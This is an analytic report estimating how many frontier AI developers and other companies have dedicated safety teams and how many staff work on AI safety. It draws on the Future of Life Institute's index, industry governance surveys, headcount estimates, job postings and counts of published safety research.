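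xAI answered the survey again in winter 2025 but not in 2026, when the reviewers found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team". That wording allows for a team too small or too quiet to matter. Had xAI repeated its 2025 answer, the reviewers would have had four people to judge, and they might still have called that inadequate for a frontier developer. The finding shows that xAI stopped providing evidence, which isn't the same as showing that the four people left.

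The rest of xAI's record gives little reason to assume a larger team. It has no papers on the institute's list, and reviewers found "gaping holes" in its testing for dangerous capabilities, including a lack of data on automated AI research. They also cited reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of others, including minors. Product-safety teams work to prevent this kind of misuse. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, has since agreed with the White House to form an internal safety team by the end of the year.

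DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have signed a set of Chinese industry commitments, last updated in July 2025, that ask companies to appoint a leader for AI safety and "establish specialized teams" to assess risks. Of the three, only Z.ai has named such a team to the Future of Life Institute. In the winter 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, the institute noted that DeepSeek employees had become more outspoken about the risks of frontier AI and that the company had contributed to safety standards. Some people at DeepSeek evidently understand the subject, but this doesn't show that safety is their main job.

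Mistral entered the index only in 2026, so it has no earlier answers. It has signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit, in which companies promise to assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to safety. A company could keep that promise with a committee rather than a dedicated team. Reviewers found that Mistral's leaders consistently play down frontier risks, so a large catastrophic-risk team would be surprising. Mistral could plausibly have a few engineers who filter its products' output, and nothing in the index rules this out.

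### How the answers have changed

Companies have become more willing to answer the Future of Life Institute's survey over the index's four editions, though the response rate fell slightly in 2026. For the *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), only xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) filled in the 85-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta emailed links to public documents, and OpenAI declined to take part. Three of seven companies responded in summer 2025, five of eight that winter and five of nine in 2026.

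Cumming (2025), in the press release *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, announced that five leading companies had participated in the survey for the first time. Five was a record, but the wording can make the change look larger than it was, because only Anthropic and Google DeepMind were new that winter. xAI and Zhipu had taken part since 2024, and OpenAI since the summer. Meta first completed the survey in 2026, the year xAI dropped out.

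Z.ai's disclosures have changed the most. In summer 2025 it told the Future of Life Institute that information about its safety teams was "company confidential". In the same questionnaire it reported testing versions of its model specially trained for dangerous tasks in areas that included biology, chemistry and cyberattacks. Neither xAI nor OpenAI reported doing this demanding work for their flagship models at the time. A year later Z.ai named the Safety Center and gave a minimum size. This is more open, though the answer covers only product safety.

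The figure of 50 that Zhipu gave in the 2024 edition counted its cybersecurity experts in February 2024, whose job was presumably to protect the company's systems from intruders. xAI reported no cybersecurity experts for the same month. Neither number measures how many people were making models safer, so comparing Zhipu's 50 with the Safety Center's "10+" would wrongly suggest that the company had cut its safety staff by up to 80%.

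### What share of the nine have a team

In the 2026 survey, four of the nine companies named a safety team. The other five are unknown, because four didn't respond and Google DeepMind left its answer blank. The share with a team could therefore be anywhere from 44%, if none of those five has one, to 100%, if they all do.

The minimum share of developers with a catastrophic-risk team is lower, at three of nine (33%), because Z.ai's team works on product safety and only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams that go beyond that. The maximum is eight of nine (89%) if Z.ai listed all its safety teams.

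Public records narrow both ranges. Google DeepMind's published work changes its entry from "unknown" to "yes" in both columns of the table below. The ranges narrow further if one accepts the reviewers' judgements about Alibaba and xAI.

| Evidence accepted | Any safety team | Catastrophic-risk team |
|---|---|---|
| Survey answers alone | 4 to 9 of 9 (44–100%) | 3 to 8 of 9 (33–89%) |
| Also Google DeepMind's published work | 5 to 9 of 9 (56–100%) | 4 to 8 of 9 (44–89%) |
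| Also the reviewers' judgements that Alibaba has a team and xAI doesn't | 6 to 8 of 9 (67–89%) | 4 to 7 of 9 (44–78%) |

The middle row is the most defensible. The judgement about Alibaba is based on two groups that nobody has described in detail, and the one about xAI is based on a lack of evidence. If xAI still has its small 2025 team and the judgement about Alibaba is correct, at least seven of the nine developers have a safety team of some kind.

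Clear answers from Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral would narrow these ranges. The ranges are not margins of error like a poll's, because the nine companies aren't a random sample from a larger group. Adding more companies therefore wouldn't make the figures for these nine more precise.

Four of the five companies that returned the survey named a safety team (80%), as did all four companies with a published answer to the question (100%). Neither figure is likely to be a good estimate for all nine companies, because those that didn't answer probably differ from those that did. The five that returned the survey also took the top five places in the 2026 index. They averaged 1.83, a little below a C, while the other four averaged 0.58. If returning the survey had nothing to do with rank, the chance of this happening would be 1 in 126.

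Part of that pattern comes from the index's scoring, because companies get credit for answering the survey and their answers give reviewers more to reward. But the five respondents also wrote 123 of the 127 research papers, a count that doesn't depend on the survey. So a calculation from the respondents alone would understate the chance that the true share is near the bottom of each range.

### Developers outside the index

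The nine companies are one reasonable list of frontier developers, but others are possible. For the 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute started from the rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote on chatbots' answers. It also considered whether companies were still investing in frontier models, and made sure to include at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had dropped out of the top ten by the April cut-off, but the institute kept it for one more edition.

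None of the four editions covers Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Cohere, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines, Moonshot AI or Tencent. If an analyst added these eight to the list and treated them as unknown, the minimum share with any safety team would fall from five of nine (56%) to five of 17 (29%). A low figure for "frontier developers with a safety team" may therefore result only from using a long list and asking few of the companies on it.

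Of the eight developers listed as unknown, Microsoft would be the easiest to reclassify. It has had an AI Red Team since 2018, and in January 2025 its members published lessons from testing 100 generative AI products. The team looks for security holes as well as harmful output, so its work is mainly product safety. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI is separate and handles governance.

Safe Superintelligence is hard to classify. When Ilya Sutskever and two co-founders launched it in June 2024, they said its only goal and product would be safe superintelligence, meaning safe AI far more capable than people. They planned to work on safety and capabilities together. The whole company could therefore be counted as a safety team, but it could also be said to have no dedicated one, because the people responsible for safety are also responsible for making the model more powerful. The Future of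 Life Institute left it out of the summer 2025 index because it hadn't released a frontier model, so outsiders had no product to test its claim against.

Amazon, Nvidia and Cohere have published safety frameworks, but a framework is poor evidence of a safety team. Among the nine companies in the index, xAI has a framework but reviewers could not find a team there, and Z.ai has a team without a framework. Nvidia has also agreed to the White House's request for internal safety teams. The index doesn't show whether Thinking Machines, Moonshot or Tencent has a team.

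The table lists the nine companies in the index, plus Microsoft and Safe Superintelligence. The dates are when each piece of evidence appeared, so a team may be older, and the company may have reorganised it since.

| Company | Named team | Kind | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Alignment science, interpretability, Frontier Red Team, safeguards | Catastrophic-risk and product-safety | Company's answer to the Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
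| OpenAI | Safety Systems and Alignment, with subteams such as Preparedness | Catastrophic-risk and probably product-safety | Company's answer to the Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Safety team, interpretability team | Catastrophic-risk | Company's research publications, April and December 2025 |
| Meta | MSL Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment Team, AI Security Team | Catastrophic-risk; role of the security team unclear | Company's answer to the Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
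| Z.ai | Safety Center (10 or more technical staff) | Product-safety | Company's answer to the Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No formal name given; a Qwen team and a company-wide security team | Unclear | Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
| xAI | "AI Safety Engineer" (three people) and "Product Safety" (one) in 2025; no meaningful team found in 2026 | Mixed in 2025 | Company's answer to the Future of Life Institute, July 2025; reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
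| DeepSeek | None named | Unknown | No answer to the Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
| Mistral | None named | Unknown | No answer to the Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
| Microsoft | AI Red Team | Mainly product-safety | Team's paper on testing 100 products, January 2025 |
| Safe Superintelligence | No separate team; safety is the company's stated purpose | Doesn't fit the categories | Founders' launch statement, June 2024 |

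## How common safety teams are among other companies that use or build AI

Most companies that work with AI are far from the frontier. Researchers who survey them seldom count safety teams and usually ask about related measures instead, such as a policy, a committee or an executive in charge.

### The first counts of AGI projects

The earliest counts covered projects trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of subjects. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2017), in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, found 45 such projects in 30 countries, most of which were not active on safety. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 in 37 countries.

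Nearly all of that 60% increase came from better searching. Fitzgerald and colleagues also searched GitHub, where programmers share code, and Crunchbase, a database of companies. Most of the projects they added were already running in 2017, and when they recounted that year, they found 70.

They also sorted the projects by how each dealt with AGI safety. "Active" projects had dedicated safety efforts. "Moderate" ones acknowledged the problem but had no dedicated efforts, and "dismissive" ones argued that the concern was mistaken. If public documents gave no basis for a judgement, they labelled the project "unspecified".

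| Engagement on safety | 2017, original list | 2017, recounted | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 13 | 16 | 18 |
| Moderate | 4 | 11 | 12 |
| Dismissive | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Unspecified | 26 | 39 | 38 |
| All projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |

The share of projects active on safety rose slightly, from 23% in 2017 to 25% in 2020, when the 2017 figure includes 25 projects missing from the original list. Only three of those 25 were active on safety, so the original list gave a higher 2017 share of 29%, which makes the share appear to fall. More than half of the 2020 projects are unspecified on safety, so the true share that year could be anywhere from 25% to 78%.

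A project could be "active" on safety without having a safety team. Fitzgerald and colleagues worked from papers, websites and news stories, and their definition required effort on safety but no dedicated staff. Thirty of the 72 projects had roughly five or fewer full-time people, and the smallest looked like one person's hobby. A project whose only developer spent every Friday on safety could reasonably count as active.

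Fitzgerald and colleagues saw three clusters. Companies that said they wanted to benefit humanity tended to be active on safety. DeepMind, for example, was working with OpenAI on safety research at the time. University projects mostly said they wanted to advance knowledge, and they tended not to be active on safety. Many of them had funding from US military research agencies. The third cluster was private companies, mostly small, that weren't active on safety either. Many of the small firms were new to the survey and hoped to sell AGI as a product.

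The contrast between companies and universities is weaker than it sounds. Of the 42 purely corporate projects, 19 (45%) were active or moderate on safety, compared with five of the 13 purely academic ones (38%). If one more of those 13 had been active or moderate, the gap would have closed.

The 2020 list is now mainly of historical interest. It includes OpenAI, DeepMind and a Facebook project, but not Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek or Mistral, which did not exist yet. Fitzgerald and colleagues also left out work on deep learning, the technique behind today's chatbots, unless its stated goal was to build AGI.

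### A policy, an owner and a team

Newer surveys cover ordinary companies, and their figures make sense only if we distinguish between an AI policy, an owner and a team. An insurer that uses AI to assess claims has a policy if it has written rules on what staff may do with the model. It has an owner if a named person or department is responsible for the model, perhaps the head of compliance, who is also responsible for preventing money laundering and data leaks. It has a team only if several people test the model or enforce the rules as their main job.

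The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), includes results from a survey run with the consultancy McKinsey. About 500 organisations took part between December 2025 and January 2026, according to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), and none of the answers came from China. IAPP, a professional association for people who work on privacy and AI governance, surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories in spring 2024 for its *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025).

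The largest of these studies, Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), used a language model to read the public reports, policies and web pages of 2,972 companies and record only what those documents explicitly stated. Analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries.

| What the company has | Result | Source |
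|---|---|---|
| Policy | 89% have a responsible AI policy | Stanford HAI |
| Policy, loosely | 43.7% publicly describe an AI strategy or guidelines | Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO |
| Owner | 91% assign main responsibility for AI governance to some function | Stanford HAI |
| Owner | 40% publicly report board or committee oversight of AI | Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO |
| Owner | 39% have a committee that deals with AI governance | IAPP |
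| Possibly a team | 31% publicly report a team or resource dedicated to AI governance | Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO |

The 89% figure is indirect. McKinsey asked what effect responsible AI policies had had, and 11% answered that their organisation had not introduced any, down from 24% a year earlier. That leaves 89%, though some of their policies may be a single page. The 43.7% is lower partly because a company can have an internal policy and never publish it. It also measures AI strategies rather than responsible AI policies, and a strategy may be mostly about adopting AI faster. Only about 27% of the companies with a strategy said they follow a recognised governance framework, such as the EU's AI Act.

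Nearly every organisation in McKinsey's survey had a function mainly responsible for AI governance, but that function usually had other duties too. Information security was the most common answer (21%), followed by risk and compliance (19%), roles specific to AI governance (17%), and data and analytics (13%). Only 5% said that no function was mainly responsible, down from 9% a year earlier.

According to the chart, the share of organisations that put AI-specific governance roles in charge rose from 14% to 17%. Stanford HAI's list of highlights misreports this, saying that such roles "grew 17%", and IAPP's *A view from DC* repeats that they "expanded by 17%". The chart doesn't count jobs, so a company with twenty AI governance specialists who report to the head of information security would fall under information security. The rise of three percentage points could easily be chance if the earlier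 survey was about as large as the later one.

The 31% figure comes closest to a count of teams, but the words "or resource" make it hard to interpret. When companies in this group specified what they had, the most common answer was a data protection officer, a post that many companies already had for privacy reasons. If that officer takes on AI as an extra duty, the company has someone responsible for AI but not a dedicated team. More specialised bodies were rare, with 3.8% of all the companies (roughly 110) reporting an AI ethics committee and 2.5% (roughly 75) reporting an AI safety and security taskforce.

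Among companies worth $50 billion or more, 46.5% reported a dedicated team or resource, compared with 22% of those worth less than $2 billion. This fits Deng and colleagues' finding that start-ups rarely have a dedicated team for responsible AI, although a company worth $1 billion would not usually be called a start-up.

IAPP's best-known figure is that 77% of organisations are "currently working on AI governance", which could include anything from a large department to one lawyer drafting a document. The committee figure is also broad, because IAPP counted committees where AI is one topic among several. Only 8% of respondents listed setting up an AI governance team among their organisation's main AI priorities, though some of the others may already have had one. IAPP found that most existing teams were small, and that half of the people doing the work were in ethics, compliance, privacy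 or legal departments.

IAPP's case studies show how differently companies organise the work. The payments company Mastercard has a dedicated AI governance team of lawyers, compliance officers, policy experts and data scientists. They screen the company's AI projects and send those that could be high-risk to a council of senior leaders. The Canadian telecoms company TELUS has a "Responsible AI Squad", which began as an informal gathering of engineers and of policy and risk staff, and meets monthly to review new uses of AI. Its members appear to have other jobs, so TELUS's Data & Trust Office, which writes policies and runs training, is the better candidate for a dedicated team.

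IAPP also says that companies often have a written policy but no dedicated employees until they decide that AI is central to their plans. They then hire people or move them from departments such as privacy. If that is right, the number of companies with a policy is a better guide to how many might have a team in a few years than to how many have one now.

### Which kinds of team the questions would find

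All three surveys are best at finding governance offices, and a team like Mastercard's would show up in any of them. McKinsey asked who is responsible for AI governance, IAPP asked people about their governance work, and Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO looked for oversight bodies and dedicated governance resources.

Fairness teams are harder to find this way. Suppose a bank's risk department employs six statisticians to check its loan models for unequal error rates. In McKinsey's survey the bank would answer "risk and compliance", and readers of the results wouldn't know the statisticians existed. An ethics committee in the Foundation's data might deal with fairness, but a committee can set rules about bias without employing anyone to measure it.

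McKinsey's questions about particular risks give some indirect evidence. Thirty per cent of respondents considered equity and fairness a relevant risk for their organisation, down from 34% a year earlier, and 22% said they were actively reducing it, down from 29%. Many more considered inaccuracy relevant (74%) and were working on it (71%). So even among organisations with someone in charge of AI, fewer than a quarter reported doing anything about fairness, and only some of those are likely to have a team for it.

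Catastrophic risk hardly appears in these surveys. McKinsey's nearest category is "autonomous/unintended system actions", which 44% considered relevant and 29% were working to reduce. An AI agent that deletes a customer database would fit that description, and most respondents were probably thinking of accidents on that scale. For national security, the figures were 12% and 6%. In the Foundation's study, a catastrophic-risk team would most likely be counted as an "AI safety and security taskforce", but such a taskforce could just as well protect the company's own systems from hackers, and taskforces are often temporary.

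The headline figures could also miss product-safety teams. For example, a games company might employ thirty people to stop its chatbot from saying sexual things to children, but describe them in its reports as content moderators.

### Why few of these companies need a catastrophic-risk team

Having no catastrophic-risk team is usually reasonable for a company that doesn't train frontier models. If a thousand customers of the same model each tested whether it helps people make biological weapons, they would mostly be repeating a test that the developer should have done properly once. Few could hire the biologists needed to do it well. They would do more good by spending the money on checking how the model performs in their own business.

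The mix of companies in the sample also keeps the figures low. More than a third of the 2,972 companies in the Foundation's study are in utilities, energy, materials or real estate, and only 355 are in information technology. If the sample contained 20 frontier developers and all had catastrophic-risk teams, they would make up 0.7% of the total. The 2.5% figure for safety taskforces is therefore almost no evidence of whether the companies that most need such teams have them.

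One exception is a company that downloads a model's weights and trains it further on virology data, which could give the model abilities that the original developer never tested or accidentally weaken its safeguards. That company needs people who can test for dangerous abilities, even if it is small. Another is an electricity company that lets AI agents control grid equipment. It has to plan for severe accidents too, though the engineers who already handle grid safety may be better placed to do this than a new AI team. The surveys don't include separate figures for companies like these.

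### Who answers and who is asking

Most people who answer surveys about AI governance work on it. McKinsey's respondents had direct responsibility for, or expertise in, AI governance, risk management or AI investment, so a company with nobody in such a job would have had trouble supplying a respondent. IAPP's audience is similarly skewed because IAPP is an association for people in the field.

This can make a large difference. Suppose that 300 out of 1,000 companies are working on AI governance, and that 40% of these answer a survey but only 5% of the other 700 do. That gives 120 answers from companies that do the work and 35 from companies that don't, so 77% of respondents are working on AI governance when the true share of companies is 30%. IAPP's survey also found 77%. Its response rates are unknown, so its true figure isn't necessarily 30%, but response rates that aren't very unusual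 could produce a gap that large.

The samples also differ by region. About 65% of IAPP's respondents worked for organisations based in North America and 5% for organisations based in Asia. In the Foundation's sample, 43% of the companies are Asian and 20% are North American. The Foundation also picked mostly large companies within each sector. Judging by size alone, its 31% probably overstates how common such resources are among companies in general.

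In IAPP's data, larger organisations were more likely to be working on AI governance. Its published percentages imply that about 56% of organisations with revenue below $100 million were doing so, compared with about 82% of larger ones. A survey that reached more small firms would have produced a lower headline figure.

Reading documents avoids the problem of who answers, but it misses what companies don't publish. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO state that 72% of companies do not report any assessment of their AI's impact. The company Thomson Reuters restated this on its own website as 72% of companies "conduct no AI impact assessments", which the evidence can't support. The 31% figure for teams likewise leaves out companies that have a team but never mention it, and it includes companies that have only a data protection officer with extra duties. The first error makes the figure too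 low and the second makes it too high, and nobody can tell which is larger without checking a sample of companies from the inside.

Survey respondents are also describing their own work, though not always favourably. In McKinsey's survey, the share of organisations with AI incidents that rated their response "excellent" fell from 28% to 18% in a year. In IAPP's survey, 64% said their AI governance budget was too small, and only 10 of 671 respondents said they would need no more staff in the next 12 months. But people who run a department have an obvious reason to say it needs more money and staff.

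Several of the organisations behind the surveys also sell to the companies they study. McKinsey sells advice on AI. Credo AI, which helped write IAPP's report, sells AI governance software. IAPP offers a professional certificate in AI governance, and its report includes an endorsement of the certificate by an executive at the technology company HCLTech. A seller benefits from the finding that most companies are taking up AI governance, because it makes the rest feel late, and from the finding that most are not doing it well enough. It therefore has little reason to question either finding, though none of this shows that anyone altered the data.

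The influence is easier to see in how they interpret the results. McKinsey reports that organisations with clear ownership of responsible AI, particularly through AI-specific roles or audit and ethics teams, score 2.6 on its four-level maturity scale, compared with 1.8 for those with no clear owner. It also finds that organisations spending $25 million or more on responsible AI get more value from AI, and concludes that such spending is "a key enabler of sustained value creation". However, companies that can spend $25 million on governance are mostly very large, and they may get more value from AI because they have more data, engineers and customers. Governance is also one of the five things McKinsey's own scale measures, so a company that appoints an owner for AI is likely to score higher even if its AI systems affect customers no differently than before.

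## How many people work on safety

A safety team can have two people or two hundred, so knowing that a company has one reveals little about how much safety work the company does. Four frontier developers named safety teams to the Future of Life Institute in 2026, but only Z.ai gave a staff number. Outsiders have had to estimate the numbers for the other three.

### Olson's count

In the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an online summary of the column, Olson counted about 373 people working full time on safety among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. Mentat puts about 200 of them at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, close to the four that xAI reported in its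 2025 survey answer.

Olson calls the count a rough estimate. According to Mentat, the counting method is undisclosed and "safety role" is undefined, so the 373 could include alignment researchers, red-teamers, content moderators and policy staff in any proportion. If half of them worked on product safety, the share working on catastrophic risk would be 1.7%.

The choice of comparison group matters just as much. Many of the 11,000 employees presumably work in sales, finance or law, and someone studying how a company divides its technical staff would exclude them. The last two rows of the table use invented figures to show the effect of excluding them.

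| Assumption | Safety staff | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olson's count, as Mentat reports it | 373 | 11,000 employees | 3.4% |
| Half of those counted do product safety | 187 | 11,000 employees | 1.7% |
| The count missed 100 people | 473 | 11,000 employees | 4.3% |
| Half of all employees are technical | 373 | 5,500 technical staff | 6.8% |

All four rows support Olson's main point that safety staff are a small minority, but not finer claims, such as that one company does twice as much on safety as another.

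The split of staff between companies also doesn't match their number of papers. If OpenAI has about 200 of the 373 and xAI has two or three, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have only about 170 between them, yet together they have about three times as many papers as OpenAI on the Future of Life Institute's list. OpenAI may employ more people who build filters and publish little, or Olson may have found its safety staff easier to identify.

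The share can also fall without anyone leaving. Mentat notes that three days after the column appeared, OpenAI was reportedly planning to nearly double its headcount during 2026. If it did so without hiring anyone for safety, the safety share would drop by almost half. But Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reported in July that AI labs were trying to strengthen their safety teams, and that OpenAI was advertising for a researcher on biological and chemical risks at a base salary of $295,000 to $445,000.

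### A much lower count from 2025

A September 2025 tally of the whole AI safety field counted far fewer people at the same companies. It estimated that the field had about 600 full-time equivalents in technical research and 500 in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. The technical figure included 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, or 85 in all. Olson's count implies about 370 at those three companies six months later. Growth can't explain the difference, because the tally's trend of 21% a year would have raised 85 to only about 94.

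Different definitions probably explain much of the gap between the two counts. The person who compiled the tally included only teams working full time on technical safety research or interpretability, and estimated their size at the companies partly from research agendas and published work. That method would miss engineers who build filters and publish nothing. The counts differ most for OpenAI, where Olson's figure is 200 and the tally's is 15. For Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined, the figures are 170 and 70. Olson's OpenAI figure plausibly includes many people who work on product safety.

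One reader of the tally was also surprised that its numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were so small. The compiler agreed that they might be too low, since both companies had grown quickly and some staff work on safety only part of the time. Another reader argued that the tally counted people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, so it left out people who do the same work under another name and included some who do something else. That reader expected the tally to have missed more people than it wrongly included.

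The three companies' share of the field depends on which estimate of their staff is used. With 85 people, they have about 14% of the 620 technical staff at organisations active in 2025, which would mean that technical safety research happens mostly outside the frontier developers. Using 370 instead raises the total to 905 and their share to 41%, assuming everyone Olson counted does technical work.

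### Microsoft's responsible AI staff

Microsoft has published its own staff numbers for responsible AI. In May 2023 it had "nearly 350 people working on responsible AI", 129 of them full time, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Ramping Up Its 'Responsible AI Program'* (2023). A year later, Microsoft said in its first transparency report that this group had grown by 16.6% in the second half of 2023, from 350 to over 400. More than half now worked on responsible AI full time, and the additions included existing employees as well as new hires, Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024) reported.

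Microsoft's full-time staff grew faster than the community as a whole. Growth of 16.6% took the community from 350 people to about 408. More than half of them were full-time, which is at least 205 people, up from 129. The full-time group therefore grew by at least 76 while the whole community grew by only about 58, so the number of part-timers fell. Microsoft was either moving some part-timers into full-time roles or replacing them with specialists.

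Center for AI Policy's *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024) estimated that the 400 people made up about 4% of Microsoft's AI workforce. It assumed that they amounted to 300 full-time equivalents and divided by 7,133, an outside estimate of that workforce in March 2023. The center called 4% a maximum because the workforce had presumably grown since. But the share could have been higher, because "more than half" of the 400 working full time could mean all of them, which would make it 5.6%. If 205 were full time and the rest spent one day a week on the work, the total would be about 244 full-time equivalents, or 3.4%.

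This last figure matches Olson's only by coincidence. Olson reportedly counted only full-time safety staff and divided by all employees, whereas the Microsoft calculation includes part-timers and divides by AI staff alone. The two figures also cover different kinds of work. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes a community that includes the Office of Responsible AI, "champions" in divisions across the company, engineers, researchers and the AI Red Team. Its members could range from someone who checks a product's paperwork for a few hours a month to someone who tests models full time by attacking them. The total doesn't show how many of them work on fairness or on catastrophic risk.

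The section on people and processes in Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) has no headcount, but the report does give figures for activity. Between July 2025 and June 2026, staff submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features for review before release, and the company reviewed more than 450 sensitive uses, such as systems that help decide who gets healthcare. These figures show that the review system is in use, but they are no substitute for staff numbers. Microsoft has automated part of the process, with employees answering a few factual questions and software directing them to the relevant requirements, so the number of reviews could double with no new reviewers.

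### What companies are hiring for

Job postings are public and dated, and companies write them for applicants rather than for critics. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) categorized the roles open at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026. Sales and related work had become the largest category at both Anthropic and OpenAI, growing over the previous year from 17% to 31% of open roles at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Research made up 12% at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

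Denain and Hutcheson don't give a separate share for safety, but their research figures give a rough upper limit on openings for safety researchers, which should be counted under research. OpenAI's 21 chip-design openings were 3% of its total, which implies about 700 openings, including about 50 in research and nearly 200 in sales. Even if all the research jobs were in safety, OpenAI would have been advertising about four sales jobs for each one. The limit doesn't apply to product safety, because engineers who build safeguards could be counted under another category.

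Job postings don't show how many people a company already employs. Denain and Hutcheson point out that a team with twenty openings could be large and growing or not exist yet, and that one listing might lead to ten hires or none. *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reports that its staff had seen fewer safety-relevant postings at OpenAI over a year and more at Google DeepMind. OpenAI may have lost interest in such roles, or it may have filled them. The charity also warns that employers often don't advertise jobs for very experienced people, who would probably lead a new safety team.

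Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page links to a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's job postings, which researchers could use to get a better answer. They could label each posting by kind of safety work, then track each kind's share from month to month and how long each job stays open.

### What companies publish

Another approach is to measure how much of a company's published research is about safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a program to collect 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. A Google language model read each title and estimated the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. The analysis then counted each item as safety or not and fitted a curve to each company's results over time.

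The safety share had risen at OpenAI, risen slightly at Google DeepMind and fallen clearly at Anthropic. This is the opposite of what Anthropic's reputation would suggest, and according to the analysis, that reputation mostly dates from around 2023. But a company's safety share can fall while its safety research grows. If a company publishes ten safety posts and five others one year, then twelve safety posts and eighteen others the next, its safety share drops from 67% to 40% even though its safety output rose by a fifth. The analysis includes this as a possible explanation for Anthropic's decline, since the company now has popular products such as Claude Code to write about. It also includes a caution against comparing the levels at different companies, because a post on a company's front page isn't equivalent to an entry in an index of papers.

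Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, counted safety papers and sorted them by topic. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, written from January 2020 to March 2025 at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used keywords and a language model to identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, and had the model assign each to one of eight categories. When a paper came from several institutions, they divided credit in proportion to the number of authors at each.

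On that basis, safety and reliability made up about 17% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. Research on ethics and bias was far more prominent at the universities, and Strauss and colleagues even say that only academics now pay attention to it.

That claim is too strong, because OpenAI's study of how ChatGPT responds to different users' names came out in 2024, within the period. Strauss and colleagues also left out system cards, where OpenAI and Anthropic report many of their bias tests, and assigned each paper only one category, so a paper on training a model to avoid stereotypes could count as alignment. Their broader finding is more believable, because a few misclassified papers wouldn't remove such a large difference.

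The number of alignment papers also isn't a count of catastrophic-risk work. Strauss and colleagues gave the model a definition of alignment that includes making AI systems functional and helpful, which any company would want for commercial reasons.

Their other main complaint is that companies neglect harms from products in use. They searched titles and abstracts for words related to medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, copyright and similar subjects, and found them in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. The gap varies by area.

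| Subject | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Accuracy, such as invented facts and coding errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |

The percentages are shares of all 1,527 company papers and 3,578 university papers. Companies devoted a smaller share of their papers than universities did to medicine and misinformation, about the same share to persuasion, and twice the share to accuracy. This fits the argument by Strauss and colleagues that commercial incentives shape the research, since customers notice when a chatbot invents a fact. But the numbers are small for both groups, and a keyword search misses any paper that describes the problem in other words.

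Strauss and colleagues want companies to give outside researchers access to data on how people use their models, and the finding supports that case. They also say Google DeepMind may be publishing less to protect its competitive position, which is a reason to distrust publication counts in general. A company has more to lose by revealing how it made a model more capable than by revealing how it made one safer. If it publishes its safety research but keeps its capabilities research secret, safety will make up a larger share of its papers than of its work. This may be part of the reason safety makes up 17% of papers in one study but 3.4% of staff in Olson's count. Another may be that staff include people who don't write papers, such as salespeople.

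### Is safety everyone's job?

Defenders of the companies respond to these numbers by saying that safety work is spread across the whole staff. A writer on the AI policy site Hyperdimensional argues that Anthropic takes a "whole of company" approach, and that this probably explains the quality of its work. Microsoft describes its programme in similar terms, citing champions in its product groups and the 99% of employees who have completed a business conduct course that covers responsible AI.

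The reply could be right. If each of the 11,000 employees in Olson's count spent one hour of a 40-hour week on safety, their time would equal that of 275 full-time employees, nearly three quarters of the 373 specialists. The arrangement is also better for some jobs, because an engineer who designs a feature can often prevent a problem with less effort than a specialist would need to find it later.

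But 11,000 people who each spend an hour a week on safety can't do everything that 275 specialists can. Designing a trial with novices or learning to interpret a model's activations takes more than an hour a week. Work done in spare time is also the first to be dropped before a deadline, as the fairness staff in Deng and colleagues' review found. And even a company that does nothing about safety can easily say that everyone is responsible for it.

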